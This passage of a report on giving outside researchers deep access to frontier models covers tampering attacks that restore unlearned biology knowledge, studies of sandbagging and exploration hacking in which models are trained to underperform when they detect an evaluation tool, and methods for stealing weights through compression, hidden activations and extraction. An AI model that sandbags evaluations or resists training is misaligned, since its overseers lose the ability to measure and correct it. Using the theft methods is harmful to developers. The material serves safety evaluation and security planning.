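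### What fine-tuning finds that prompting misses

Che, Casper and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches directly in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*. They used eight "unlearning" methods to try to make Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, forget biological knowledge that could be misused. They saved eight checkpoints from each method and added one published model, for a total of 65 models.

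They then tried to bring the knowledge back with 11 attacks. Five searched for effective prompts. The other six tampered with the model: two disturbed its internal numbers as it ran, one pruned its weights, and three fine-tuned it. The measure was accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing gives about 25%. These are the results for the original model and for the best checkpoint from four of the methods:

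| Model | Accuracy before attack | After the best prompt attack | After the best tampering attack | Conversation quality out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of Language Memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| Random Misdirection for Unlearning | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Tamper Attack Resistance | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

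An evaluator with only prompts would have concluded that representation rerouting had worked, but fine-tuning with at most 16 steps and 128 examples showed that it had not. The one method that held up had damaged the model so badly that it could barely hold a conversation. On 64 of the 65 models, the better of two fine-tuning attacks did at least as well as the best prompt attack. Prompt attacks that the UK AI Security Institute had kept secret from most of the team were a harder comparison, and fine-tuning matched or beat them on 60 models.

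Most of the biology knowledge was probably still in the weights before fine-tuning, although two of the three fine-tuning attacks used biology papers and might have taught it again. A single training step on 64 examples raised accuracy by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods, and so little training is unlikely to have taught that much from scratch.

How much this matters for a closed model depends on who the attacker is. A thief with the weights can fine-tune them, so the tampering column is the right estimate. Customers can only send prompts, so for them the column is a cautious upper estimate that may be far too high. For Erasure of Language Memory, the tampering figure is 71%, against 38% for prompt attacks. Tampering results helped only modestly to predict which models would be vulnerable to prompt attacks. Adding them to a statistical model that already used prompt attack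 results raised the correlation with the worst prompt result from 0.77 to 0.83.

Che and colleagues studied versions of one 8-billion-parameter model. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) confirmed the main point on 21 open-weight models from three families, though they measured willingness to help with harmful requests instead of hidden knowledge. They ran nine attacks on every model, with 40 settings for each, and counted only results where the model lost no more than 10% of its score on a general test. Every model, including five versions of Llama that other researchers had hardened against harmful use, scored above 0.74 on a 0-to-1 scale of harmful compliance under at least one attack. Without the 10% limit, some models scored even higher but may have been too damaged to give practical help.

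Few developers run adversarial fine-tuning tests on their own releases. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, knew of only one leading open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer had reported such tests before release. They also note that the best defences last only a few hundred training steps when outsiders test them.

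### When fine-tuning misleads

A jump in the score after fine-tuning can mean that the model was hiding an ability or that it has just learned one. Fine-tuning on one correct transcript raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, but the password that unlocked Oak raised it by only 13. Taylor and colleagues warn that the larger figure could mislead an evaluator about how much Oak was hiding. The clearest case of teaching was tic-tac-toe, where the opponent always played the same way. A model that had seen one winning game could repeat its moves, and most models rose to nearly 100%. One of the harmless models gained 10 points on science questions, which kept the blue team suspicious of it. Running the same training on a model known to be honest helps distinguish hidden abilities from new ones, but their honest reference model also gained 10 points on one set of tasks.

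The demonstrations also have to come from the right task. Training on other tasks helped unlock Cedar, which underperformed broadly, but it does not reliably expose a model like Oak, which hides a single skill. For some dangerous abilities, an evaluator has no correct answers to train on.

Reinforcement learning should fill this gap because it needs only a grader, but a model can avoid being trained by deliberately never trying the right answer, which researchers call exploration hacking. Suppose a model answers a question eight times, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If it gets two right, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes the right answers more likely because they score above the average. If it gets all eight wrong, every answer scores the average and training has nothing to reinforce.

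In *Exploration Hacking*, Jang, Falck and colleagues (2026) built models that engage in exploration hacking. They rewarded Qwen3-14B, an open model, for failing a biology test. Under reinforcement learning, a version that had learned to give any wrong answer improved from 25% to over 50%, while a version that always chose the shortest option did not improve. They trained another version to write faulty code whenever the task contained a line loading Inspect, a testing tool from the UK AI Security Institute. It passed about 65% of tests without the line and 20% with it. Reinforcement learning did not close the gap, but fine-tuning on correct solutions from a smaller model closed the gap within about 100 steps.

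Jang and colleagues trained their models to resist. They found that current leading models can reason about holding back when they know enough about their training, but they did not find that any had resisted a real training run. An evaluator should still ask for both forms of access, because each can work where the other fails.

Two papers suggest that some elicitation may not need new weights. *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (2026) reports that, on multiple-choice reasoning, steering recovered hidden ability as well as fine-tuning did in eleven password-locked models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. On programming, steering worked only for three models that specialise in code. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) describes changing selected attention heads, the parts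 of a layer that move information between tokens, with little effect on models that were answering honestly. In the Llama experiment of the previous section, steering recovered at most a quarter of the lost accuracy, so success depends heavily on where researchers intervene and what they add. If the new results hold on larger models and on less artificial faults, a host could offer steering first, since it creates no new checkpoint, and keep fine-tuning for cases where steering fails.

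### Studying how training changed a model

To study a model's training history, researchers need checkpoints that only the developer has. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a joint project of Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined whether reinforcement learning had taught o3 to please its grader. The researchers took checkpoints from one of o3's training runs, before any safety training, and made two copies of each. They fine-tuned one copy on invented documents describing a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty, and the other on documents with the two preferences reversed. They then gave both copies tasks that the models could finish only by breaking a promise.

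The copy of the late checkpoint that had learned that the grader rewards finishing broke the promise 87% of the time, compared with 9% for the copy that had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier checkpoint, the figures were 40% and 24%. The difference between the copies is the relevant measure, and it is more reliable than the rates themselves because documents about honesty seem to make a model more honest whichever side they favour.

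The researchers could have put the grader's preference in a prompt, but a capable model might disbelieve it or recognise that it was being tested. The training was simple enough for a fixed-objective service that accepts plain documents, provided the company also offered the checkpoints. Outsiders can do part of this work on open models. Højmark and colleagues also tested a version of gpt-oss-120b that others had trained to cheat for reward. It shifted towards the grader's preference by an average of 86 points, compared with 33 for the unmodified model. That result does not show what happened during o3's own training.

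### Full copies and adapters

How a project saves its fine-tuned variants strongly affects how many copies of the weights exist. Each full variant of the trillion-parameter model is another 1 TB file that can run on its own.

A low-rank adapter, or LoRA, is a small add-on file that stores the changes fine-tuning makes to a model's weights in compressed form. For a matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 numbers, a rank-16 adapter consists of one matrix of 10,000 by 16 and another of 16 by 10,000. Multiplying them gives a full-sized matrix of changes, which the computer adds to the original. The two thin matrices hold 320,000 numbers in total, about 0.3% of the 100 million in the full matrix.

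The toy layer shows why the changes can be compressed. Its fine-tuning step added about 0.054 and 0.027 to the "yes" row and subtracted the same amounts from the "no" row. Multiplying the column (1, −1) by the row (0.054, 0.027) gives all four changes, so a rank-1 adapter would have stored the step exactly. Here the adapter needs four numbers, as many as the layer has weights, but for a large matrix it needs far fewer numbers than there are weights.

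If the trillion-parameter model consisted entirely of such matrices, it would have 10,000 of them, and their adapters would hold 3.2 billion numbers, or 6.4 gigabytes at two bytes each. A project that stores the base model and ten full variants has eleven files that a thief could run, totaling 11 terabytes. If it uses ten adapters instead, it has one such file, plus 64 gigabytes of adapters that are useless without it. The project can also load the base model once and switch between adapters.

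The saving has limits. Software often merges an adapter into the base weights to run faster, and saving the merged model creates another full-size variant, so an access agreement should specify whether this is allowed. An adapter that removes refusals is also dangerous to leave unsecured if someone has already stolen the base model. Adapters do not reduce the number of training checkpoints either. A study like the one on o3 that compared an early and a late checkpoint of the large model would need 2 TB before any fine-tuning began.

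Some studies need full fine-tuning as well as adapters. Jang and colleagues built their locked models with adapters alone. But in Che and colleagues' experiments, adapters and full fine-tuning succeeded on different models, and the result of 64 out of 65 uses the better of the two each time. A worst-case test should therefore include both. Eight of the nine attacks in *TamperBench* change the weights, so running each with 40 settings produces 320 trained versions of every model. Saving all of them in full for the trillion-parameter model would take 320 TB. A host that tests each version and deletes it before training the next stores only one extra copy at a time.

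### Variants without safeguards

Deep access creates a risk of misuse as well as theft. Charnock and colleagues point out that a malicious evaluator could ask a helpful-only variant for help with a cyberattack. Limits on outgoing data would not prevent this, because written instructions for an attack may be only a few kilobytes. When people fine-tune their own variants, screening the training data is not a reliable defence, because attackers can craft examples that pass the filter but still remove the model's safeguards.

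A model variant made for a study can stay on the host's servers, where the company can log its use and delete it when the study ends. If the company already keeps a helpful-only variant for its own tests, letting an outsider query it requires a new account but no new copy of the weights.

Misuse is hard to spot in logs because legitimate evaluators also routinely ask for help with attacks. Reviewers can tell the difference only if they have the test plan in advance and read the logs while the study is running. Hosts need a register of variants so that they can delete every copy, including backups and merged files. Deletion makes results harder to repeat. The host can keep the training data and settings to rebuild the variant later, but Charnock and colleagues warn that those data could help someone remove the safeguards.

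These controls should be stricter for more capable models. Casper and colleagues count thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned to disable safeguards, and anyone can download them. A supervised variant of a closed model adds little danger if it is no more capable than these. A variant of a model well ahead of them could give a dishonest evaluator help that is unavailable elsewhere, so the company should have someone read its logs every day.

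## Counting the copies and access routes a scheme adds

A researcher's application lists operations, such as reading three layers or training ten variants. To judge the risk, the host has to work out which copies of the weights and which access routes those operations would add. The company already runs the model for customers and staff, so its existing servers and employees are the baseline.

### Four lists to draw up before granting access

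The host can start by listing new copies of the weights, including those that never appear in an application for access, such as backups, checkpoints, merged adapters and files left on disk after a crash. A file sent to another institution usually becomes at least three copies, because the recipient stores it, backs it up and loads it onto graphics chips. Each copy on the list needs a location and a deletion date.

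Hosts can easily count the researchers' accounts, but are more likely to forget the new software that runs beside the weights and the administrators of the machines the researchers use, who can often read any file on those machines. Accounts also stay active after projects end, so Charnock and colleagues suggest temporary accounts that are disabled automatically.

For outputs, the host should record how many numbers the researchers will receive, at what precision, and whether they can choose the inputs. People also take knowledge away with them. Charnock and colleagues warn that evaluators who work for several companies may unintentionally pass on what they learned about one company's systems.

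For each entry, the host then notes who could misuse it and who could lose it by accident. Tlaie and Farrell recommend sorting threats by intention and capacity, since a careless student and an intelligence service require different precautions. Losses also vary in severity, since the host can cancel a stolen password but not a stolen copy. *Can Open Be Too Open?* (Zingg, Tramèr and colleagues, 2026) adds that attackers can use a model's weights to improve their attacks on it, so a theft also endangers the service the company still runs. Developers have no simple, robust way to patch a weakness that attackers find, and may have to retrain the model.

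Suppose four researchers want to refit a probe on the trillion-parameter model. They need activations at three layers for 2,000 prompts, one vector each time. That makes 6,000 vectors of 20 kilobytes, or 120 megabytes. The host could arrange this in several ways, and the lists might look like this:

| | Interface on servers that already run the model | Separate machine on the host's premises | Weights sent to a university |
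|---|---|---|---|
| New weight copies | None | 2 (stored, loaded) | 3 (stored, backed up, loaded) |
| New accounts | 4 researchers | 4 researchers, 1 administrator | 4 researchers, 6 administrators |
| New machines and software | The interface software | One machine and its software | The university's cluster and backup system |
| Data that leaves the host | 120 MB of activations | Results that the host has reviewed | 1 TB of weights |

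The lists are for comparing ways of running the same study and spotting entries the study doesn't need. Adding up the rows would give a meaningless total, because one extra copy matters far more than one extra account.

### RUSI's Access–Risk Matrix

The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence and security think tank, has published a more systematic guide to what can go wrong, *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026). It draws on three workshops and on consultations, which together involved 39 experts, including staff of AI companies, evaluators and security specialists. Google supported the project.

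The Access–Risk Matrix has a row for each type of access: text queries, reading a model's internals, changing them, configuration settings, training data, evaluation data, connected tools, and the computing infrastructure. The columns are risks, three of which need defining. "Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about how a company trains its models to build a similar one. "Access persistence" means access stays open after the agreed period and somebody exploits it. "Weaponisation" is an outcome, the use of the model to do real harm.

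A rating of high means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. Medium means that the access helps noticeably, and low that it helps indirectly or a little. These are the ratings for the types of access that safety researchers most often request:

| Risk | Text queries | Reading internals | Changing internals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model theft | Medium | High | Medium |
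| Capability reconstruction | Low | Medium | None given |
| Model manipulation | None given | None given | High |
| Jailbreak or safety bypass | High | Medium | High |
| Weaponisation | Medium | Medium | High |
| Accidental exposure | Low | High | Medium |
| Credential compromise | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Access persistence | Medium | None given | High |

Hurel and colleagues conclude that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest type of access, since it lets an attacker tamper with the model. They call their ratings "merely indicative" and acknowledge that some of the threats are hypothetical. Most of their real-world cases come from settings other than third-party evaluation. One involves a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accuse of stealing trade secrets, and another involves the theft of login tokens from a sales chatbot.

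The matrix works well as a checklist, but its categories are too broad for choosing between schemes. "Reading internals" covers both activations and weights, and its high theft rating is based on direct copying of the weights. In the example above, the interface and the shipment to a university both fall in that row, although the interface adds no copies and the shipment adds three. A host can use the matrix to check for overlooked risks, then use the count to see how much of each risk a scheme adds. The labels also need care, because Hurel and colleagues borrow AL3 from Charnock and colleagues but include full access to the weights in it.

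### Copying the file

Weights can leak in three ways: somebody copies the file, calculates the weights from the model's outputs, or trains another model to imitate those outputs.

A thief who copies the file has to move it. One terabyte (8 trillion bits) takes about 13 minutes to move over a data-centre connection of 10 gigabits per second, but about 93 days if the only way out carries 1 megabit per second. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) therefore includes hardware limits on the speed of connections between data centres and the outside world among its recommended measures.

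Those times assume that the thief sends the weights uncompressed. Companies already compress models somewhat to run them cheaply, but a thief can compress them much further because extra training can repair the damage afterwards. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 16 bits per weight to 1.15 and retrained it on a billion tokens, about 0.01% of the text in its original training. Its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell only from 56.5% to 54.9%. They describe this as 16-fold compression. A model already stored at one byte per weight would shrink about sevenfold.

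The evidence for larger models is weaker. A 7-billion-parameter model at 1.52 bits per weight fell from 70.5% to 48.5%, though Brown and colleagues gave it only a twentieth as much retraining. For a 70-billion-parameter model they suggest that 0.1 bits per weight may be possible, a 160-fold saving on 16-bit weights. This rests on how closely the compressed weights matched the originals. They did not check whether the model still worked. Applied to the trillion-parameter model, the figures give these times:

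| Bits per weight | Size | At 10 Gbit/s | At 1 Mbit/s | Evidence that the model survives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 TB | 13 minutes | 93 days | No compression |
| 1.52 | 190 GB | 2.5 minutes | 18 days | Large loss at 7 billion parameters, with little retraining |
| 1.15 | 144 GB | 2 minutes | 13 days | Small loss at 1.5 billion parameters |
| 0.1 | 12.5 GB | 10 seconds | 28 hours | Weight error only |

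A security team should probably plan for 13 days rather than 93. Even 13 days may be too long an estimate, because Brown and colleagues found that larger models lost less precision for the same compression.

A slow transfer helps the defender only if someone is monitoring for it. Brown and colleagues model detection as a fixed chance each day. If that chance is 5%, a 93-day theft succeeds less than 1% of the time and a 13-day theft about half the time. At the 0.1% they assume in their own estimates, the success rates are 91% and 99%, so neither the cap nor the compression makes much difference.

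In their scenario, the thief has already broken into the servers and hides the weights inside ordinary chatbot replies. Text can hide little data, since they estimate that a customer receives about 30 kilobytes of it a day and that a thief could use a tenth of that. A research interface could hide much more. A single activation vector from the trillion-parameter model takes up 20 kilobytes and looks like noise, so an intruder could pass off pieces of the weights as activations. A 144-gigabyte project allowance would have room for a compressed copy of the whole model. The probe study needs less than a thousandth of that allowance, which is a good reason to base each project's allowance on its list of outputs.

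This arithmetic does not apply to a person who can plug a drive into the machine. Brown and colleagues exclude that case, but a host that invites researchers on site has to consider it.

A thief can also collect the weights in pieces. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (Long, Hewa Koneputugodage and colleagues, 2026) studies networks of volunteers who train a model together, each holding only a few layers. Someone who keeps leaving and rejoining under new names can eventually gather every layer. To prevent this, Long and colleagues repeatedly apply a random transformation to the weights on one side of a boundary between layers and its inverse to the weights on the other. The whole model behaves as before, but pieces from different times do not fit together. Repairing mismatched pieces by fine-tuning took at least 60% of the tokens needed to train from scratch. Brown and colleagues got around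 a related defence for a single layer with a few dozen training steps, though recovering a whole model was much harder.

Few AI companies split their models among volunteers, but many may approve scripts that return a small part of the weights to each project. One matrix per study looks harmless because the trillion-parameter model has about 10,000 of them, but these releases can add up, so the host needs a running total of which parts of the weights it has released across all projects and years.

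### Calculating the weights from outputs

*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka et al., 2024) describes the best-known attack of this kind on commercial language models. The attack exploits the shape of the last layer, which turns an internal vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the trillion-parameter model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each answer comes with 100,000 scores, all computed from an internal vector of only 10,000 numbers. Once an attacker has collected 10,000 such lists of scores, every new list is a weighted sum of the old ones, and the point at which this happens reveals the model's width, which is the length of that vector. A standard matrix calculation on the lists then gives the last layer's weights, up to an unknown change of coordinates.

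No commercial service returned a score for every token. OpenAI's service returned log-probabilities for the five most likely tokens and let customers raise the scores of tokens they chose. Carlini and colleagues used this to push four new tokens into the top five with each request and reconstruct the full list. With OpenAI's permission, they recovered the last layers of two small models, ada and babbage, for under $20 and found that the models' widths were 1,024 and 2,048. They also found the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo for about $200 and $800. They estimated that recovering the full last layers of those versions would cost about $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do it. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive.

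In the trillion-parameter model, the last layer would hold a billion weights, or 0.1% of the total, and Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to reach the layer before it. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (2024) describes the same weakness but concludes that providers need not change their practices, because knowing a model's width does little for a competitor and customers can use the method to detect when a provider has changed the model.

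Activations reveal far more about a layer's weights if they come in pairs of input and output vectors. An attacker could use such pairs to solve for the toy layer's weights. Likewise, 10,000 independent pairs are enough to solve for one large matrix with 100 million weights, because each pair supplies 10,000 linear equations, one for each number in the output. A token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most 17 bits, so an attacker with only text would need at least 48 million tokens to determine the same matrix at one byte per weight, even if the tokens carried no other information. The equations that connect tokens to weights also run through every layer, and nobody knows how to solve them for a large model.

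Researchers usually read the vectors between layers and seldom need such clean pairs. A vector passes through several matrices and some nonlinear steps between one layer and the next. Shi and Fu (2026), in *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation*, tested how much those steps protect the weights. They isolated one common component, the feed-forward block, which combines three matrices and a nonlinear function. The attacker could feed the block any vector and see the output, but could not see inside the block.

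Copies of six layers of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, produced outputs that typically differed from the originals by less than 0.001%. This took about 28 million queries for most layers. By my count from the reported figures, that is more than 500 returned numbers for each weight recovered, compared with one in the linear case.

The result depended on running the block in 64-bit arithmetic. Shi and Fu also ran part of a block in the 16-bit format that commercial services commonly use. There, about 10 million queries produced a copy with a typical error of 4.6%, and only 2% of its weights matched exactly. None of their copies reproduced every stored weight.

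Shi and Fu stress that customers of a text service cannot carry out this attack, because they can neither set a block's inputs nor see its outputs. A research interface may allow both. Carlini and colleagues had listed reasons why older extraction methods fail on commercial language models, including that customers can send only tokens and that the outputs have limited precision. An interface that lets a researcher write any vector into one point of the model and read the exact vector at the next point removes both of these obstacles. The others, including attention and the model's size, remain.

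The attack's queries differ sharply from those of a normal study. The probe project needs 6,000 vectors, while the attack needs millions of queries to one block, many of them in pairs with opposite signs. At 10 to 100 milliseconds each, 10 to 28 million queries take between 27 hours and 33 days. Shi and Fu suggest limiting the rate of queries, watching for such pairs and rounding the returned numbers. They tested only the last of these, and found that rounding to 16 bits raised the typical error to between 2% and 8%, which weakens the attack but does not stop it.

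Gradients also help an attacker copy a model. Carlini and colleagues cite a 2019 result that anyone who can compute the gradients of a simple two-layer network can copy it almost bit for bit. *Extraction meets Distillation* (2026) calls its experiments "assisted" extraction because they use gradients, hidden activations and some of the true weights.

Without such help, extraction has succeeded only on tiny networks. *Navigating the Deep* (2025) reports recovering at least 93% of the effective weights in each deeper layer of a network with about 14,000 weights, assuming the attacker already knows the earlier layers. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) covers attacks in which the attacker sees only the predicted label. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) extends the theory to attention, in a simplified setting with no immediate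 practical implications. The trillion-parameter model is about 70 million times larger than the network in *Navigating the Deep*, so a host has much more reason to worry about what its research interface returns than about ordinary text outputs.

### Training an imitation

An attacker may be able to imitate a model without its weights through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek might have distilled OpenAI's models, and Hurel and colleagues include this case under model theft. Brown and colleagues note that imitations made from queries alone usually perform much worse than the original.

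*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) raises the possibility that refusals limit the damage from imitation, since a model that declines dangerous requests gives an imitator no dangerous answers to learn from. A helpful-only variant lacks that protection. An account on such a variant adds no copy of the weights, but it may be the best source of training data for someone who wants to imitate the model's most dangerous abilities.

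Log-probabilities make imitation more efficient because they show the probability the model assigned to every alternative token. The UK AI Security Institute's red team relied on this when it trained Cedar to match a weaker model's probabilities. For the trillion-parameter model, a full list of log-probabilities takes up about 200 kilobytes per token at two bytes a number, while the token itself takes up about two bytes. Many studies need log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens.

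The host should record how many tokens each account may draw from a helpful-only variant, and how many log-probabilities come with each token. A study with 2,000 prompts and 1,000-token answers would produce 2 million tokens. That is very little for copying a model's general ability, but copying one narrow skill could take much less data.

### Whether the scheme lowers the host's security level

RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* grades a developer's security by the attackers it could probably stop. Security level 1 (SL1) is enough to stop amateurs. SL2 adds professional hackers who attack opportunistically, SL3 adds criminal syndicates and insiders, SL4 adds routine operations by the most capable state cyber services, and SL5 adds those services' top-priority operations.

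A company can claim one of these security levels only if every copy of its weights meets it, because a thief will choose the least protected copy. If a company at SL3 sends its weights to a university that meets only SL2, the model is effectively at SL2. To stay at SL3, the company has to hold the university to the same standard, and few university clusters were built to keep out criminal syndicates.

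A separate machine on the host's premises can maintain the existing security level if it sits behind the same controls as the other copies. Managing its users is harder because SL3 covers insider threats, so a visitor who could read the weights needs the same screening as an employee with that access. The enclave's hardware and supervision may also have their own weaknesses.

An interface on existing servers adds no copies of the weights, but it can still weaken their security. RAND recommends concentrating the weights on a few monitored systems, authorising fewer people to access them and hardening the interfaces. New research software that runs beside the weights is one more interface to harden. Raising a 1 Mbit/s limit to 10 Gbit/s so that researchers can download activations would also cut the time needed to steal an uncompressed copy from 93 days to 13 minutes.

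These levels concern theft of the weights, not how much a dishonest researcher could do with a helpful-only variant, so a scheme can add a serious risk of misuse without changing the level.

### Whether a moderate number of researchers is safe

Zach Stein-Perlman, who writes about AI companies' safety practices, argues in *Labs should give deeper model access to independent safety researchers* that companies can share more than they do. He accepts that they should restrict some kinds of access to avoid in effect leaking the weights. But he thinks a company could open its model in limited ways to "a moderate number" of outside researchers without losing control of it. He uses "deeper access" to mean helpful-only versions, fine-tuning, activations and logits, and perhaps a service in which researchers send code and the company runs it. He gives no numbers, but counting the copies and access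 routes a scheme adds can supply some.

If fifty research teams each received the weights and made three copies, there would be 150 new copies. If each team had a 1% chance of leaking the weights in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak that year would be about 39%. The 1% is an assumption, but *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* also warns that more recipients make a leak both more likely and harder to trace.

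Stein-Perlman does not propose sending out weights. With access through an interface, fifty teams of four add 200 accounts and no copies. A thief may well steal one of those passwords, but could then do only what that account permits, and the host can close it. If every team runs a probe study of the size described above, the fifty teams receive 6 gigabytes of activations in total, about a twenty-fourth the size of a compressed copy of the model. If each team may instead download 1 gigabyte a day, their combined allowance exceeds the size of that copy within three days. His claim therefore holds for activations if the host sets allowances by need and adds them up across teams.

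Fine-tuning passes the same test only under stricter terms. If fifty teams each saved ten full variants of a model, they would leave 500 files of 1 terabyte each, and a thief could run any of them. Teams add no full copies if they train adapters and never merge them into the base model.

The number of users matters most for helpful-only variants, where a cap on data does not prevent misuse. Each new user adds conversations to review, and even a reviewer who samples the logs can cover only a limited number. For this kind of access, a "moderate number" of users is as many as the company's staff can follow.

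Stein-Perlman also suspects that companies limit access partly because they fear headlines about researchers getting their models to do frightening things. A host that keeps the four lists can separate that worry from security concerns. For the probe study run through an interface, any security argument against access has to be based on four accounts, some new software and 120 megabytes of activations.

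## Remote access to activations through a research interface

The probe study in the previous section assumed that the host already had an interface for reading activations. University researchers have built such interfaces for open models. The most prominent is the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), which a team at Northeastern University developed with funding from the US National Science Foundation (NSF). It keeps large models loaded on shared machines, and researchers send it experiments through a free Python library called NNsight.

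### One experiment from code to result

*NNsight and NDIF* (Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the system with a small steering experiment on Llama 3.1 8B. The researcher gives the model the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three activations in layer 16 to 10 at the last word. This reverses the model's answer, for example from "truth" to "lie".

The researcher's computer first downloads an outline of the model, which gives the names and sizes of the layers but contains no weights. The researcher then writes the experiment in PyTorch, a standard programming library for neural networks, inside a marked block of code. NNsight records the block as a graph to run later, which lists the operations and shows which of the model's internal values each one reads or overwrites. It can also check immediately whether the array sizes are compatible, which catches many mistakes before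 anything is sent to the server. The graph cannot contain cycles. For instance, an experiment cannot use the output of layer 20 to change layer 16 in the same run, because layer 16 has already run by then.

When the block ends, NNsight sends the graph to NDIF as a text file, and a router passes it to the machines that hold the requested model. A very large model is split over several machines. Each machine holds a slice of the weights, receives the whole graph and runs its part. In the example, the model runs as usual up to layer 16, where the graph's instructions set the three numbers to 10, and then computes the rest of its answer. The change affects only that run, so other users still get the original model.

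The researcher receives only the values marked with a "save" command. In this example, those are the model's output scores, and the researcher's computer picks the word with the highest score. If the researcher had put that step inside the block, only a single number would have come back. For the trillion-parameter model, this would cut the output from about 200 kilobytes per token to a few bytes.

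Sending the experiment to the model is also faster than sending activations to the researcher. Petals, a system in which volunteers each host some of a model's layers, sends activations to the user, who changes them and sends them back. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues compared it with NDIF, which runs the experiment where the model is hosted, over a connection of about 60 megabytes per second. The two were about equally fast for ordinary use, but NDIF was much faster for patching. Moving less data also helps hosts worried about security, because they can set a lower egress limit.

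### What NDIF offers in 2026

NDIF is free to use. Its *Get Started* lists several sizes of Llama 3.1 and DeepSeek-R1 among the hosted models and refers users to a status page for the full list. According to NDIF's *The Fabric*, the service runs on Delta, a supercomputer at the University of Illinois, and is open to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or a US collaborator, but anyone may install the software on their own machines. NDIF remains part of federal plans, and NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* features it in a review of the National AI Research Resource, a programme that gives scientists computing time.

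All of these are open-weight models. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues name the lack of closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude as a key limitation, though they think companies could support the system while keeping their weights secret. No company appears to have opened a closed frontier model to outsiders through NDIF or a similar public interface. Unfamiliarity with the idea is not the obstacle, since Anthropic had built Garçon, an internal tool for remote experiments on its models, by 2021.

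*eDIF* (Heithoff, Kalogiannis and colleagues, 2025) describes a six-week pilot of a European copy of NDIF at Ansbach University of Applied Sciences in Germany, with 16 researchers from seven countries and eight graphics cards. A model with 70 billion parameters took up five of the cards. Patching and the logit lens were among the most popular methods, and traffic peaked at more than 700 requests in a day. Most requests succeeded, but models sometimes froze, downloads of activations took up to 30 minutes, and the researchers could not train a dictionary on the server. About half of them estimated that the system saved them 10% to 30% of their time, though few gave feedback. The pilot had no security limit because anyone can download the models they studied, so bandwidth alone made raw activations awkward to export.

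### The interface that Bucknall and Trager proposed

Bucknall and Trager left activations out of their "research API" because they considered activations too sensitive and the methods that use them too immature. Most of their design still suits an interface that includes activations. Their classification is especially useful for separating permission to compute with activations from permission to export them. A researcher can train a probe on activations without seeing their values, or switch off part of a model without knowing what it was doing before, so a host can allow computation freely while restricting export.

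Their interviewees disagreed about how much this would hide. One thought that researchers could trace causes through a model without learning the actual numbers. Another expected any such interface to reveal the number and size of the model's components. NNsight supports the second view, since it starts by showing the user an outline of the model. A developer that wants to keep its architecture secret could supply a mock model instead. OpenMined, an organisation that builds privacy software, has proposed a similar method in which auditors write their code against fake pieces of a system and the owner then runs it on the real one.

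Version stability means that a model stays available after its successors appear, so that others can repeat a study. For a closed model, this also gives the host more weights to protect, which Bucknall and Trager do not take into account. Each retained version of the trillion-parameter model adds another terabyte, so the host should agree on an end date for it.

Documentation should identify the exact model version, explain how the developer fine-tuned it and describe its training data. Bucknall and Trager cite an author who attributed a model's odd behaviour to training on human feedback, then learned after publication that the model had probably not been trained that way. They propose sharing sensitive details only with the most trusted researchers, which may limit what those researchers can publish. Partial information is sometimes enough. For example, someone studying how behaviour changes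 with model size may need only the relative sizes of the models in a family.

Bucknall and Trager propose tiers of access, with no numerical limit per user. Researchers who have earned more trust would get more sensitive functions, perhaps under a confidentiality agreement, and nobody would get more access than their project needs. A board independent of the company's own research could decide on applications. Heithoff and colleagues plan individual accounts, user roles and quotas on GPU time. Such quotas share out scarce GPU time fairly, but they do not protect weights, because copying a file takes little computing time. A host of a closed model also needs a quota on the bytes returned.

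The interface can run on the same servers as the commercial service or on separate ones. Bucknall and Trager lean towards separate servers if heavy security would slow down the service for paying customers. Separate servers would mean loading one more copy of the trillion-parameter model, so the host should try the shared servers first.

### Restricted operations or free code

Garçon lets Anthropic's researchers run any code inside the model. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues point out that this makes it unsafe for users to share a running copy, because one user's code could interfere with another's. Each user therefore needs a separate copy, and ten researchers using the trillion-parameter model at once would need ten. NNsight's graph avoids the need for separate copies, because the server receives a list of known operations and can inspect it before running anything.

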